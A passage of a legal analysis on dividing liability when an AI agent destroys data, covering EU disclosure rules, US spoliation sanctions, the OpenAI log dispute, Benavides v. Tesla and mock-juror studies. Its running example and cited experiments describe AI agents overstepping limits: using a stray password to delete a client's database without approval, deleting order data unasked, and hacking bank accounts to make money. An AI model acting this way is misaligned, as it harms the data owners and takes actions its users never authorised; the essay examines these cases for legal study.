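Many EU countries have had very limited disclosure rules, according to Taylor Wessing's *Product liability directive*. Article 9 of the EU's new directive changes this for product claims. The bookkeeper's client can't use it for business data, but the private owner of deleted family records could. If the owner presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court requires the software firm to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The firm can also obtain evidence from the owner, for instance about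 backups.

The preamble to the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) adds that a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying its evidence. This could help a claimant who would otherwise receive a million lines of raw log. To protect trade secrets, a court can restrict who sees a document or attends a hearing, or allow access only to a redacted version. American courts use protective orders for much the same purpose. Since a software firm can ask for these protections, it rarely has a good reason to withhold its system prompt altogether.

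### The European presumptions

The claimant must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. Article 10 makes the defect and the causal link easier to prove through presumptions, which a court accepts as true unless the defendant rebuts them. The right-hand column gives examples of how the software firm might rebut them.

| What triggers the presumption | What the court presumes | Possible rebuttal |
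|---|---|---|
| The firm fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | Other evidence that the agent was as safe as people were entitled to expect |
| The agent breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect | Evidence that the agent was safe despite the breach |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use causes the damage | A defect | Evidence that the agent worked properly and an intruder deleted the files |
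| The agent is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | Evidence that a person using the same password deleted the files |
| Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever is too difficult to prove, or both | Evidence that proof is not so difficult, or that the defect or link did not exist |

The presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult will probably matter most for AI. Many national courts require a high degree of probability, but under this presumption the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. According to the preamble, the claimant should not have to explain how an AI system's characteristics make causation hard to establish. The defendant can dispute that proof is excessively difficult, and a complete, readable log would be good evidence.

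The preamble also applies the presumption for broken safety rules to products that lack legally required logging. This is of limited use to the owner of the family records, because the AI Act's logging duties would probably not cover the bookkeeper's agent, and the firm could argue that those duties exist to prevent other kinds of damage.

### Carelessness and intent under Rule 37(e)

In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence. According to *Amended Rule 37(e) what's new and what's next in spoliation*, the rule applies only when a party lost information it should have preserved for litigation, the loss occurred because the party failed to take reasonable steps, and nobody can restore or replace the information. A motion under the rule fails if a copy exists elsewhere, so the client should first ask the database host and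 the model company for their records. JD Supra notes that reasonable steps need not be perfect.

If those conditions hold and the loss harms the other party's case, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". It might stop the software firm from arguing that the bookkeeper approved the deletion, or let the client tell the jury that the firm lost the record.

A court may impose the severe sanctions only if it finds that a party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. It may then presume that the lost information was unfavourable to that party, instruct the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the case against that party. Such a presumption, called an adverse inference, doesn't require separate proof that the loss harmed the other side, according to *Rule 37(e) the new law of electronic spoliation*.

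Several federal appeals courts used to allow an adverse inference for mere negligence. The committee behind the 2015 amendment rejected this approach even for gross negligence, as the National Law Review explains. The change protects a company that makes an honest mistake with a huge volume of data, but it leaves the client with the difficult task of showing intent. Deleting one approval record the day after receiving the client's letter, while keeping the rest of the log, would strongly suggest intent. A firm that forgets to switch off a monthly deletion program probably lacks it.

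State courts have their own rules, and some still allow an adverse inference for carelessness.

### The ChatGPT logs

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. It wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often the chatbot reproduced its articles, but the logs also contained the private conversations of people uninvolved in the dispute. The *Times* and several other publishers later filed a motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). In it, they say the *Times* asked OpenAI in January 2024 to preserve user requests and model outputs, and they allege that OpenAI still deleted billions of conversations, including chats that users had chosen to delete.

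On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected, citing its users' privacy, but in June District Judge Sidney Stein refused to lift the order. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). That is a fair reason to keep a sample of deleted chats, since leaving them out could bias the evidence, but a weaker reason to keep all of them, because most people who delete a chat are probably just protecting their privacy. OpenAI later restored users' control over their chats, according to its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*.

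The publishers then asked OpenAI for 120 million conversations but accepted its proposal of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI later offered to search the sample itself and provide only the relevant conversations. Wang rejected that offer, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

OpenAI first produced the sample with 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation, and Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. The publishers also say that OpenAI had replaced more than a million conversations in the sample because it had deleted the originals. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs but put off a decision on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in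 IP Suit* (2026).

The publishers filed their sanctions motion on 9 July 2026. They accuse OpenAI of hiding its ability to search the logs, and they ask the court to find that the logs show substantial copying, or would have shown it if OpenAI had produced them properly. The motion relies partly on Rule 37(b), which allows sanctions for disobeying a court order and does not mention intent to deprive. A preservation order may therefore help a claimant much more than a letter asking for records to be preserved.

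OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). OpenAI's timeline of the lawsuit, which has entries up to 30 October 2026, lists no ruling on the sanctions motion.

If the bookkeeper's client asked only for the log of a single task, the privacy problem would be much smaller. But to prove a design defect, the client might also want to know how often the agent used stray passwords in other offices. The software firm could answer from labelled fields showing where each password came from and whether anyone approved its use, without disclosing the text of anyone's instructions.

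### Yao's rule for missing logs

Yao counts missing or self-serving logs as evidence of defective design. Yao would also let courts respond to such logs by drawing an adverse inference against whoever controlled the logging, or by shifting the burden of proof to that party. This would cover a gap in Rule 37(e), which applies only to information that a party had and lost, and so does not reach a firm that never recorded approvals.

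That gap rewards firms for not keeping records. The next table shows a firm's average payment on a $100,000 claim, using hypothetical probabilities of losing and ignoring legal costs.

| | Firm keeps a log | No log, ordinary burden | No log, presumption against the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless firm | $90,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Careful firm | $10,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |

Under the ordinary burden, the careless firm saves $70,000 by keeping no log. It still saves $10,000 under the presumption, so deterring the worst firms might also require a fine or a stronger presumption. A careful firm does better with a log under either rule. But if a disk failure destroys the log, the presumption could cost that firm $70,000, which is a good reason to let it explain the loss and offer other evidence.

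Yao's rule works better as a rule of evidence than as a theory of defect. The missing log didn't cause the database deletion, so it can't by itself satisfy the requirement that a defect caused the loss. It can justify presuming that the missing record would have confirmed the client's account of the deletion. That presumption would be difficult to obtain in federal court if the log was lost through carelessness, because Rule 37(e) reserves adverse inferences for intentional losses. A state could still change the burden of proof in its own liability law.

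A small deployer that sells an agent built on another company's model can record its own settings, approvals and tool calls, and everything it sends to the model and receives back. It can't record how the model company trained the model or what that company's internal filters did. Missing approval records should therefore count against the deployer, and missing filter records against the model company.

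The EU disclosure duty respects this division because it covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, but the presumption for claimants who face excessive difficulty proving their case does not. The preamble justifies that presumption by citing the manufacturer's expert knowledge, but a three-person company using another company's model may understand the model little better than the claimant. It could ask the model's developer for a contractual right to see the developer's records, though it may lack the bargaining power to get one.

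Sometimes the user controls the only log. If the bookkeeper's office had run an open model on its own computer and deleted the log before anyone noticed the loss, the deletion might have been routine. Deleting the log after the client complained would be much more suspicious, and Yao's rule should then count against the office. Claimants can destroy evidence too, and OpenAI accuses the *Times* of secretly deleting records of its own use of OpenAI's models. The EU directive contains no presumption against a claimant who withholds or destroys a log, so any penalty has to come from national law.

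### The bookkeeper's case with and without the approval record

If the full log survives, it shows that confirmation was off by default and that the agent requested no approval. The client can use it to prove that the agent had no working confirmation gate, and the software firm can't blame the bookkeeper for approving the deletion. The client must still show that a gate or a password block would probably have prevented the loss. The replay helps show this. The parties can then argue about their shares of the $100,000.

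Suppose the records of settings and approvals are gone, but the tool calls and the database host's log survive. The firm argues that the bookkeeper clicked "Allow". The bookkeeper denies seeing an approval screen, but the employer may be liable if the denial is false. Another customer's copy of the same version could show that confirmation was off by default, but not whether this office had turned it on.

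If the court finds the two accounts equally likely, the client fails to prove that the agent skipped approval, and the firm fails to prove that the bookkeeper gave it. The client would then recover nothing from the firm on a claim based only on the missing gate. The client could still win with the argument about the password block, which doesn't depend on approval.

The reason for the missing record may change the result.

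| Why the approval record is missing | Likely position in federal court |
|---|---|
| The firm's software never recorded approvals | Rule 37(e) does not apply, but the client can argue that the firm designed its logging badly. |
| Routine deletion removed it before anyone expected a claim | The firm faces no sanction. |
| The firm carelessly deleted it after the client's letter | The court can stop the firm from arguing that the bookkeeper approved. |
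| The firm deleted it to keep it from the client | The court can tell the jury to presume that the record would have hurt the firm, or enter judgment for the client. |

Yao's rule would help the client most where the software never recorded approvals. It seems fair in that case, because recording them would have cost the firm almost nothing. The rule is harder to justify where the firm routinely deleted the record. A court should then ask whether the firm kept it long enough for an ordinary client to discover the loss and complain.

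## Dividing the loss into shares

Suppose the client proves its case and the court accepts that the law compensates for lost data. In an American jury trial, the jury then answers yes or no on a verdict form to whether each party was careless or sold a defective product, and whether that helped cause the loss. It writes a percentage beside each party for which it answered yes, and the percentages must add up to 100. The judge uses the state's rules to convert the percentages into dollar amounts.

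Jurors get little legal guidance on what percentage of responsibility to assign each party. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* on apportionment lists as factors how bad the conduct was, including whether the person knew of the risk, and how strongly it was connected to the harm. It has no formula for combining the two. The jury may also have to weigh a user's careless instruction against a defective product.

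Jurors seem better at ranking the parties than at choosing exact figures. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans act as mock jurors in invented AI cases. Participants first answered yes-or-no questions about each party, such as whether it caused the harm and whether it should or could have prevented it. When the answers were worse for one party than for another, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% when the shares were randomly shuffled. But when two parties had identical answers, their shares differed by at most ten percentage points only 37% of the time, not far above the 27% for shuffled shares. A finding that the software firm was more at fault than the bookkeeper therefore deserves more confidence than a finding that its share was 40% rather than 50%.

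For the bookkeeper's case, assume that the jury settles on these shares.

| Party | Share of fault | Share of the $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The client | 10% | $10,000 |
| The user (the bookkeeper and the employer together) | 30% | $30,000 |
| The deployer (the software firm) | 40% | $40,000 |
| The developer (the model company) | 20% | $20,000 |

Most of the user's 30% share is for the password in the shared folder. That share would be high for a vague instruction alone. The employer pays the user's entire share.

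### The same shares under different rules

Under comparative fault, the client's own 10% comes off the award, which leaves $90,000. States differ on who owes that sum. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the client collects $30,000 from the employer, $40,000 from the software firm and $20,000 from the model company. Under joint and several liability, the client can collect the whole $90,000 from any one of them, and would probably choose whichever is easiest to sue. If the software firm pays the full amount, it can then seek contribution of $30,000 from the employer and $20,000 from the model company. When every defendant can pay, each ends up paying the same amount under both rules, but under joint and several liability the firm has to collect from the other defendants instead of the client having to do so.

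Contributory negligence is much harsher, because a client with any fault recovers nothing. The missing backup would therefore defeat this client's entire claim. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia still have versions of this rule, and Maryland's highest court declined to abolish it in 2013.

| Rule | Client receives | User pays | Deployer pays | Developer pays |
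|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fault with several liability | $90,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Comparative fault with joint and several liability, after contribution | $90,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Most states compromise by setting a threshold. The client's compensation falls in proportion to its fault until that fault reaches 50% or 51%, depending on the state, and then drops to zero. Some states also make a defendant liable for the whole award only if its own share of fault is large enough. With a threshold of 51%, the software firm, at 40% fault, would owe only $40,000.

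When joint and several liability depends on a threshold share of fault, it matters who counts as one party. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case in which the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The state's threshold was 60%. The court added the two shares because an employer is responsible for its employee's fault, and the resulting 64% made the employer liable for the whole award.

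The two companies may also have agreed on a different split in their contract. If the model company promised to cover any claim caused by its model, the software firm can hold it to that promise. The client never signed the contract, so it can still enforce the judgment as it stands.

### When the user cannot pay

Now suppose the bookkeeper's employer is insolvent and cannot pay its $30,000. The rules that gave the same result before now differ on who bears that loss.

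Under several liability, the client collects $60,000 from the two companies and bears $40,000 of the loss, despite having only 10% of the fault. Under joint and several liability, the client still gets $90,000, and the companies usually split the missing $30,000 two to one, in proportion to their own shares.

A third rule spreads the missing share over all the remaining parties, including the client. Their shares of 10, 40 and 20 add up to 70, so the client bears 10/70 of the whole loss, the software firm 40/70 and the model company 20/70.

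| Rule, with the user insolvent | Client bears | Deployer pays | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $40,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $10,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Reallocation in proportion to fault | $14,286 | $57,143 | $28,571 |

Reallocating an insolvent party's share in proportion to fault has good legal support. In the 1983 California case *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, two solvent defendants had 10% and 40% of the fault, and the insolvent ones had the rest. The court refused to split the shortfall equally and raised the two shares to 20% and 80%. In another California case that year, *Ambriz v. Kress*, the court made a driver who was suing absorb part of the shortfall because the driver was also at fault. Nguyen and colleagues note that Connecticut, Illinois and Oregon have statutes that reallocate in proportion.

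Reallocation seems the fairest of the three rules for the bookkeeper's case. A client with no fault would absorb none of the shortfall, and a client with 10% of the fault would absorb a small part. Several liability also has the drawback of rewarding companies for blaming whoever is bankrupt. Each percentage point of fault that the software firm's lawyer shifts to the employer saves the firm $1,000 and costs the client $1,000. Companies reply that joint and several liability can make a firm with 1% of the fault pay for everyone, and that it attracts lawsuits against whoever has money. Reallocation reduces the first problem only where the client or another solvent party can share the burden.

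### Fault and causal contribution

The jury's percentages mix blame with causation. Other methods leave blame out and measure only how much each factor contributed to the loss. A common one is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide a group's gains among its members.

A simplified version of the bookkeeper's case has three factors: the vague instruction (the user), the missing confirmation gate (the deployer) and the missing backup (the client). The vague instruction and the missing gate together cost $20,000. The missing backup raises the loss to $100,000. Every other combination costs nothing, since a clear instruction or a working gate would have saved the database.

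The method adds the factors one at a time and assigns each factor the increase in the loss when that factor is added. These shares depend on the order, so the method averages each factor's share over all possible orders.

| Order of arrival | Instruction | Missing gate | Missing backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, gate, backup | $0 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Instruction, backup, gate | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
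| Gate, instruction, backup | $20,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
| Gate, backup, instruction | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Backup, instruction, gate | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Backup, gate, instruction | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Average | $36,667 | $36,667 | $26,667 |

The client's share is well above the jury's 10%, because the missing backup adds $80,000 to the loss when the other two factors are already present. The bookkeeper and the software firm have equal shares, because neither one's error causes any loss without the other's. Most jurors would probably blame the firm more.

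The method assumes that somebody knows the loss for every combination, including those that never happened. The replay of the bookkeeper's task could supply rough estimates, but a clearer instruction did not prevent every deletion in the replay, so "costs nothing" is a simplification. The method also gives every order equal weight, although the client had gone without a backup long before the bookkeeper typed anything.

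Its most serious weakness is that the answer depends on how someone lists the factors. Suppose we count the software firm's omission as two factors, a missing gate and a missing block on unassigned passwords, where either safeguard would have prevented the loss. With four factors, the firm's two shares add up to $53,333, the user's share falls to $26,667 and the client's to $20,000. The firm's bill rises by $16,667 even though the facts are the same. Each side's expert would have a reason to prefer a different list.

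Courts don't use Shapley values, mainly because the law excuses parties who took reasonable care. A careful user whose instruction helped set off a deletion owes nothing in negligence, but a Shapley calculation would still give that user a share of the loss. Courts sometimes separate a loss by cause before they divide it by fault. A court could decide that the missing backup had nothing to do with the first $20,000 and compare the client's fault with the others' only for the remaining $80,000. The client would then bear the same $10,000 if it had 12.5% of the fault for that part.

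### Benavides v. Tesla

Juries have already had to divide fault between a person and a partly automated system in cases about cars. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami weighed the fault of a distracted driver against that of the company whose software was doing some of the driving. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, it was the first of these cases in which the victim was a third party, like the bookkeeper's client.

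On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, which steers within a lane and controls the car's speed while the driver watches the road. The system limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

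The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the pretrial evidence. McGee's own statements were strong evidence against him. He told the police that he had looked down for his phone and run the stop sign, and he accepted that watching for signs was his job. He would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph.

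The evidence against Tesla concerned what its system had let him do. The owner's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could turn it on along this two-lane rural road. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often stopped, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. Just before the crash, the car detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian but sounded no alert.

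In August 2025 the jury found that a defect in the car and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. It assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee. The victims' compensation totaled about $129 million before it was divided. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss.

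Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so the plaintiffs could not collect McGee's 67%, about $86 million, from Tesla. They had settled with him separately. Few drivers could pay anything close to that sum, so several liability can cost an injured person a lot of money when the user has most of the fault. Each percentage point of fault that the jury assigned to Tesla instead of McGee added about $1.3 million to Tesla's share.

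The jury imposed punitive damages on Tesla alone, so a company with a third of the fault owes about 74% of all the money awarded. Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

### The crash data

The plaintiffs spent years trying to get the car's "collision snapshot", a record of what its cameras detected. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla right after the crash and then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did. Throughout discovery, Tesla maintained that it had never received the complete snapshot. In April 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) concluded that Tesla had possessed it.

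In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the car's Autopilot computer from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who examined a copy of its contents. Within minutes he found data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the upload. A member of Tesla's Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy in its central database, but Tesla later said in court that the data had always been on its servers.

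Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but she ordered it to repay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving the data. The jury still heard about the dispute. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably affected the verdict significantly.

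Both sides then relied on the same recording. It shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, and planning a path straight through the Tahoe. The plaintiffs said this proved that the car should have warned McGee, while Tesla said it proved that he had time to react. At 62 mph, the car would cover 170 feet in less than two seconds, so a warning might have come too late. Each side has a better argument about an earlier moment. McGee had looked away from a road he could have seen for 11 seconds, and Tesla had let him keep using Autopilot after 23 strikeouts.

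### The appeal

In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone had caused the crash, because his foot on the accelerator overrode the car's safety features and no car sold in 2019 could have stopped in time. It called the evidence about the data irrelevant and prejudicial. It also asked the judge to cut total compensation to at most $69 million, which would have reduced Tesla's share to $23 million.

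Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports Tesla and focuses on three missing features: a block on using Autopilot outside suitable roads, a camera to check the driver's attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The Chamber says these were not standard in 2019 and that the extra braking could have made cars stop for nonexistent hazards. The point about braking is reasonable, but the brief is weaker on the first feature, since Tesla itself had told drivers not to use Autosteer on unsuitable roads.

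Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least apply a Florida cap on punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The states would limit these damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million and Tesla's total bill to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

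The driver's 67% share should not be the starting point for users of AI agents. McGee had accepted a duty to watch the road every second, and he broke it while speeding. The bookkeeper had no comparable duty to watch the agent. Despite McGee's recklessness, the jury assigned a third of the fault to the maker of a system meant to be closely supervised, so a firm whose agent deletes things without asking has reason to expect a larger share. This is only one verdict, though, and juries don't explain how they choose their numbers.

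### Colorado's relative-fault rule

The Tesla jury applied general tort law, but Colorado has passed a statute on dividing fault for automated decisions. Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced the state's earlier AI Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Nguyen and colleagues describe section 6-1-1707 as requiring courts to allocate fault between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The section applies to claims under the state's anti-discrimination law over consequential decisions that automated technology materially influenced.

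If an employer uses a screening tool that unlawfully rejects older applicants, for example, the court would compare the relative fault of the employer and the tool's developer, so neither could treat the discrimination as entirely the other's responsibility. The rule wouldn't help the bookkeeper's client, whose claim doesn't involve discrimination. Even where it applies, the court must still decide what percentage of the fault to assign to each party.

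### Where mock jurors put the AI's share

A real verdict form has no line for the AI system, so real verdicts can't show how much blame jurors would have put there. Nguyen and colleagues designed their experiment to find out. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, which produced 398 sets of answers, in three phases:

- In the first phase, participants divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that built and deployed the AI, and the AI system itself.
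- In the second, they learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three.
- In the third, they learned how certain legal rules turn percentages into money. They then divided the fault once more while a calculator showed the effect of their figures.

One of the cases closely resembles the bookkeeper's. The owners of an electronics store and a neighbouring restaurant share a server, which the store owner manages. The store owner ignores two emails recommending free backups and clear labels. The restaurant owner gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix a slow website. The AI finds the disk full, assumes that order data older than a week is irrelevant, and deletes it without asking. Most of the data belongs to the store, which loses $100,000. In the second phase, participants assigned the store owner 41% of the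 fault on average. The bookkeeper's client deserves a much smaller share, because the client didn't manage the system or ignore any warnings, but 10% may be too low if a jury thinks every business should have backups.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one of them. They did so most often where the AI had clearly contributed to the harm. Participants blamed the AI in 37% of the answers about the deleted-data case, compared with 16% in a case where nothing showed that the AI had made the recording a scammer used. Some participants treated the AI as a separate wrongdoer. One juror gave it 65% of the fault for deleting important data without checking with anyone, and declined to blame the company because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Air Canada made a similar argument about its chatbot.

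When participants could no longer blame the AI, they had to reassign its share. Nguyen and colleagues say that blame "leaks" when it goes to the victim or the user, and they measure this in two ways. In one case, three participants each initially assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, but their second answers differed.

| Answer in the second phase | Victim | Company | User |
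|---|---|---|---|
| The company takes all of the AI's 15% | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| All three shares grow in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| The victim and the user take more than that | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The absolute measure uses the first row as its reference, so it detects leakage in the other two rows. The proportional measure uses the second row as its reference and detects leakage only in the third. Neither measure counts very small changes.

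| Who gained blame | Absolute measure | Proportional measure |
|---|---|---|
| The victim only | 23 | 10 |
| The user only | 31 | 13 |
| Both | 17 | 3 |
| Total | 71 of 97 answers (73%) | 26 of 95 answers (27%) |

The proportional measure leaves out two answers that gave the AI all of the fault, because there were no other shares to scale up.

The 73% figure depends on the view that the company should answer for its AI as it would for an employee or a defective product. There are good arguments for that view, but a participant who scales up the other shares proportionally hasn't judged the victim more harshly. The 27% figure is better evidence that some people do. The distinction matters less for how much the victim recovers. On a $100,000 loss, the victim in the table would recover $90,000 if the company took the AI's share, $88,000 after proportional scaling and $75,000 under the third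 answer.

The study has important limits. The participants were online workers with at least a bachelor's degree. They read a paragraph about each case, heard no witnesses or lawyers, and did not deliberate with other jurors, who might have corrected an odd allocation. Only 74 of them supplied the 97 answers that blamed the AI. No comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list, so some of the changes may come from people thinking again. Because one company both built and deployed the AI in every case, the results don't show how jurors would divide fault between the software firm and the model company.

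The third phase tested whether jurors adjust their findings to get the result they want, for example by giving a victim 49% when 50% would mean no compensation. One participant did this and otherwise repeated the same explanation. But only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold after participants learned of it, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could impose joint and several liability on careless deployers and users of generative AI without much risk that jurors would invent fault. The evidence for that is weak because, although the estimated effects were small, the ranges around them included an increase of nearly 15 percentage points for one rule. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a study of real verdicts by Best and Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to put a victim above 50% in states where doing so ended the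 claim.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that joint and several liability would also not help a victim who has been assigned the AI's share of the blame. It protects the victim if the user is insolvent, but the court still deducts the victim's own percentage of fault from the award.

### Whether people blame the machine or the nearest human

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame can fall too heavily on the human operator nearest to an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb blame and protect the system and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

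In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told 50 people about a user who asks an AI to make money. The AI does so by hacking into bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and the user's at 45. They rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42.

A second experiment with 159 people varied how much the AI decided for itself.

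| What the AI decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | User as cause | AI as cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the user told it to hack the accounts | 87 | 47 | 82 | 62 |
| The means | 50 | 74 | 51 | 80 |
| The goal and the means | 49 | 73 | 48 | 78 |

Most of the difference came from whether the user chose the harmful means. Letting the AI also choose the goal made almost no further difference. The bookkeeper's case belongs in the middle row, so these results suggest ordinary people would blame the agent more than the bookkeeper. The results also fit fairly well with Yao's view that users should be held less responsible for means they did not choose.

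Two further results from Carro and Lagnado complicate this. When they swapped the roles, with an AI giving the instruction and a human carrying it out, participants rated the human as more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. When they added the developer to the story, participants saw the developer as a strong cause and lowered their ratings for the user, but not for the AI. A user's lawyer therefore has good reason to tell the jury about the companies that built the agent.

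These findings conflict with Elish's account less than they appear to. Carro and Lagnado used a separate scale for each party, so a participant could give the AI 80 without lowering the user's rating. A verdict form divides a fixed 100% and leaves the AI out. When Nguyen and colleagues imposed those conditions, some of the AI's blame moved to the user, as Elish would predict. Some also moved to the victim, but a victim who never operated the system is not a crumple zone in Elish's sense. On the proportional measure, most participants who had blamed the AI did not shift extra blame to either the user or the victim.

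The studies of cars that Nguyen and colleagues review have conflicting results. Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that people blamed the automated driver less than the human one when both made mistakes. A year later, Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more in the situations they tested. *Benavides v. Tesla* doesn't resolve this conflict. The jury assigned McGee most of the fault, but he had been speeding and looking for his phone, so his share may have been no more than he deserved.

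In the bookkeeper's case, a judge's instructions about the agent could matter more than any of these tendencies. Suppose the jurors think the agent deserves 30% of the blame, the client 7%, the user 21%, the software firm 28% and the model company 14%. If they leave the agent out and scale up the rest, they get the shares assumed above, with 10% for the client and 40% for the software firm. If the judge tells them to count the agent's conduct as the software firm's, the firm's share becomes 58% and the client's stays at 7%. The client's award rises from $90,000 to $93,000, and in a state with a 51% threshold for joint and several liability, the client could collect the full award from the firm.

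## Charging the user, as car sharing and other platforms do

The bookkeeper's employer would owe its $30,000 share only after a trial that could cost each side more than that. Car-sharing companies recover money from their users without a trial, because the user agrees beforehand to pay for damage and leaves a card on file. The software firm could write similar terms for its agent. Some AI companies already do part of this by making users responsible for whatever their agents do.

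### One car-sharing claim from booking to final bill

On Turo, private owners (hosts) rent their cars to drivers (guests). Turo checks a guest's driving licence before the first trip, and the guest then picks a protection plan. Turo's *Protection plans* (2026) lists four choices for American guests.

| Plan | Most the guest pays for eligible damage | Deposit after a damage report |
|---|---|---|
| Premier | $0 | None |
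| Standard | $500 | $500 |
| Minimum | $3,000 | $500, or $3,000 if nobody can drive the car |
| Declined | No limit, up to the car's value plus fees | $500, or $3,000 if nobody can drive the car |

The limits do not apply to interior or mechanical damage. A guest who breaks Turo's terms of service or uses the car recklessly loses the limit altogether.

Turo illustrates a claim with an invented guest named Jeff, who has the Minimum plan. Guests like Jeff should photograph the car and upload the pictures before driving away. Vandals break into Jeff's car while it is parked at his hotel.

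After the trip, the host has to photograph the damage. Under Turo's *Earnings plans*, American hosts have 24 hours to submit the photographs, unless they cannot get to the car. Turo rejects any photograph without data showing its date, time and location. In Canada, hosts must also report the damage within 24 hours of the trip's end, according to Turo's *Resolving damage by filing a claim* (2026).

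Turo then checks that the damage happened during the trip and charges Jeff's card a $500 deposit. An assessment puts the damage at $1,900. Turo adds $75 for handling the claim and $75 for the appraisal, bringing the total to $2,050. Turo would first try to collect from whoever was at fault, but nobody has identified the vandals, so it turns to Jeff's own car insurer. The insurer subtracts his $1,000 deductible, refuses to cover the fees and pays $900. That leaves $1,150, so after the deposit Jeff gets a final invoice for $650.

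Jeff did nothing wrong, but Turo's *Damage claim charges* (2026) makes guests responsible for eligible damage whether or not they caused it. If his insurer had paid the same amount, he would have owed $500 under the Standard plan and nothing under Premier.

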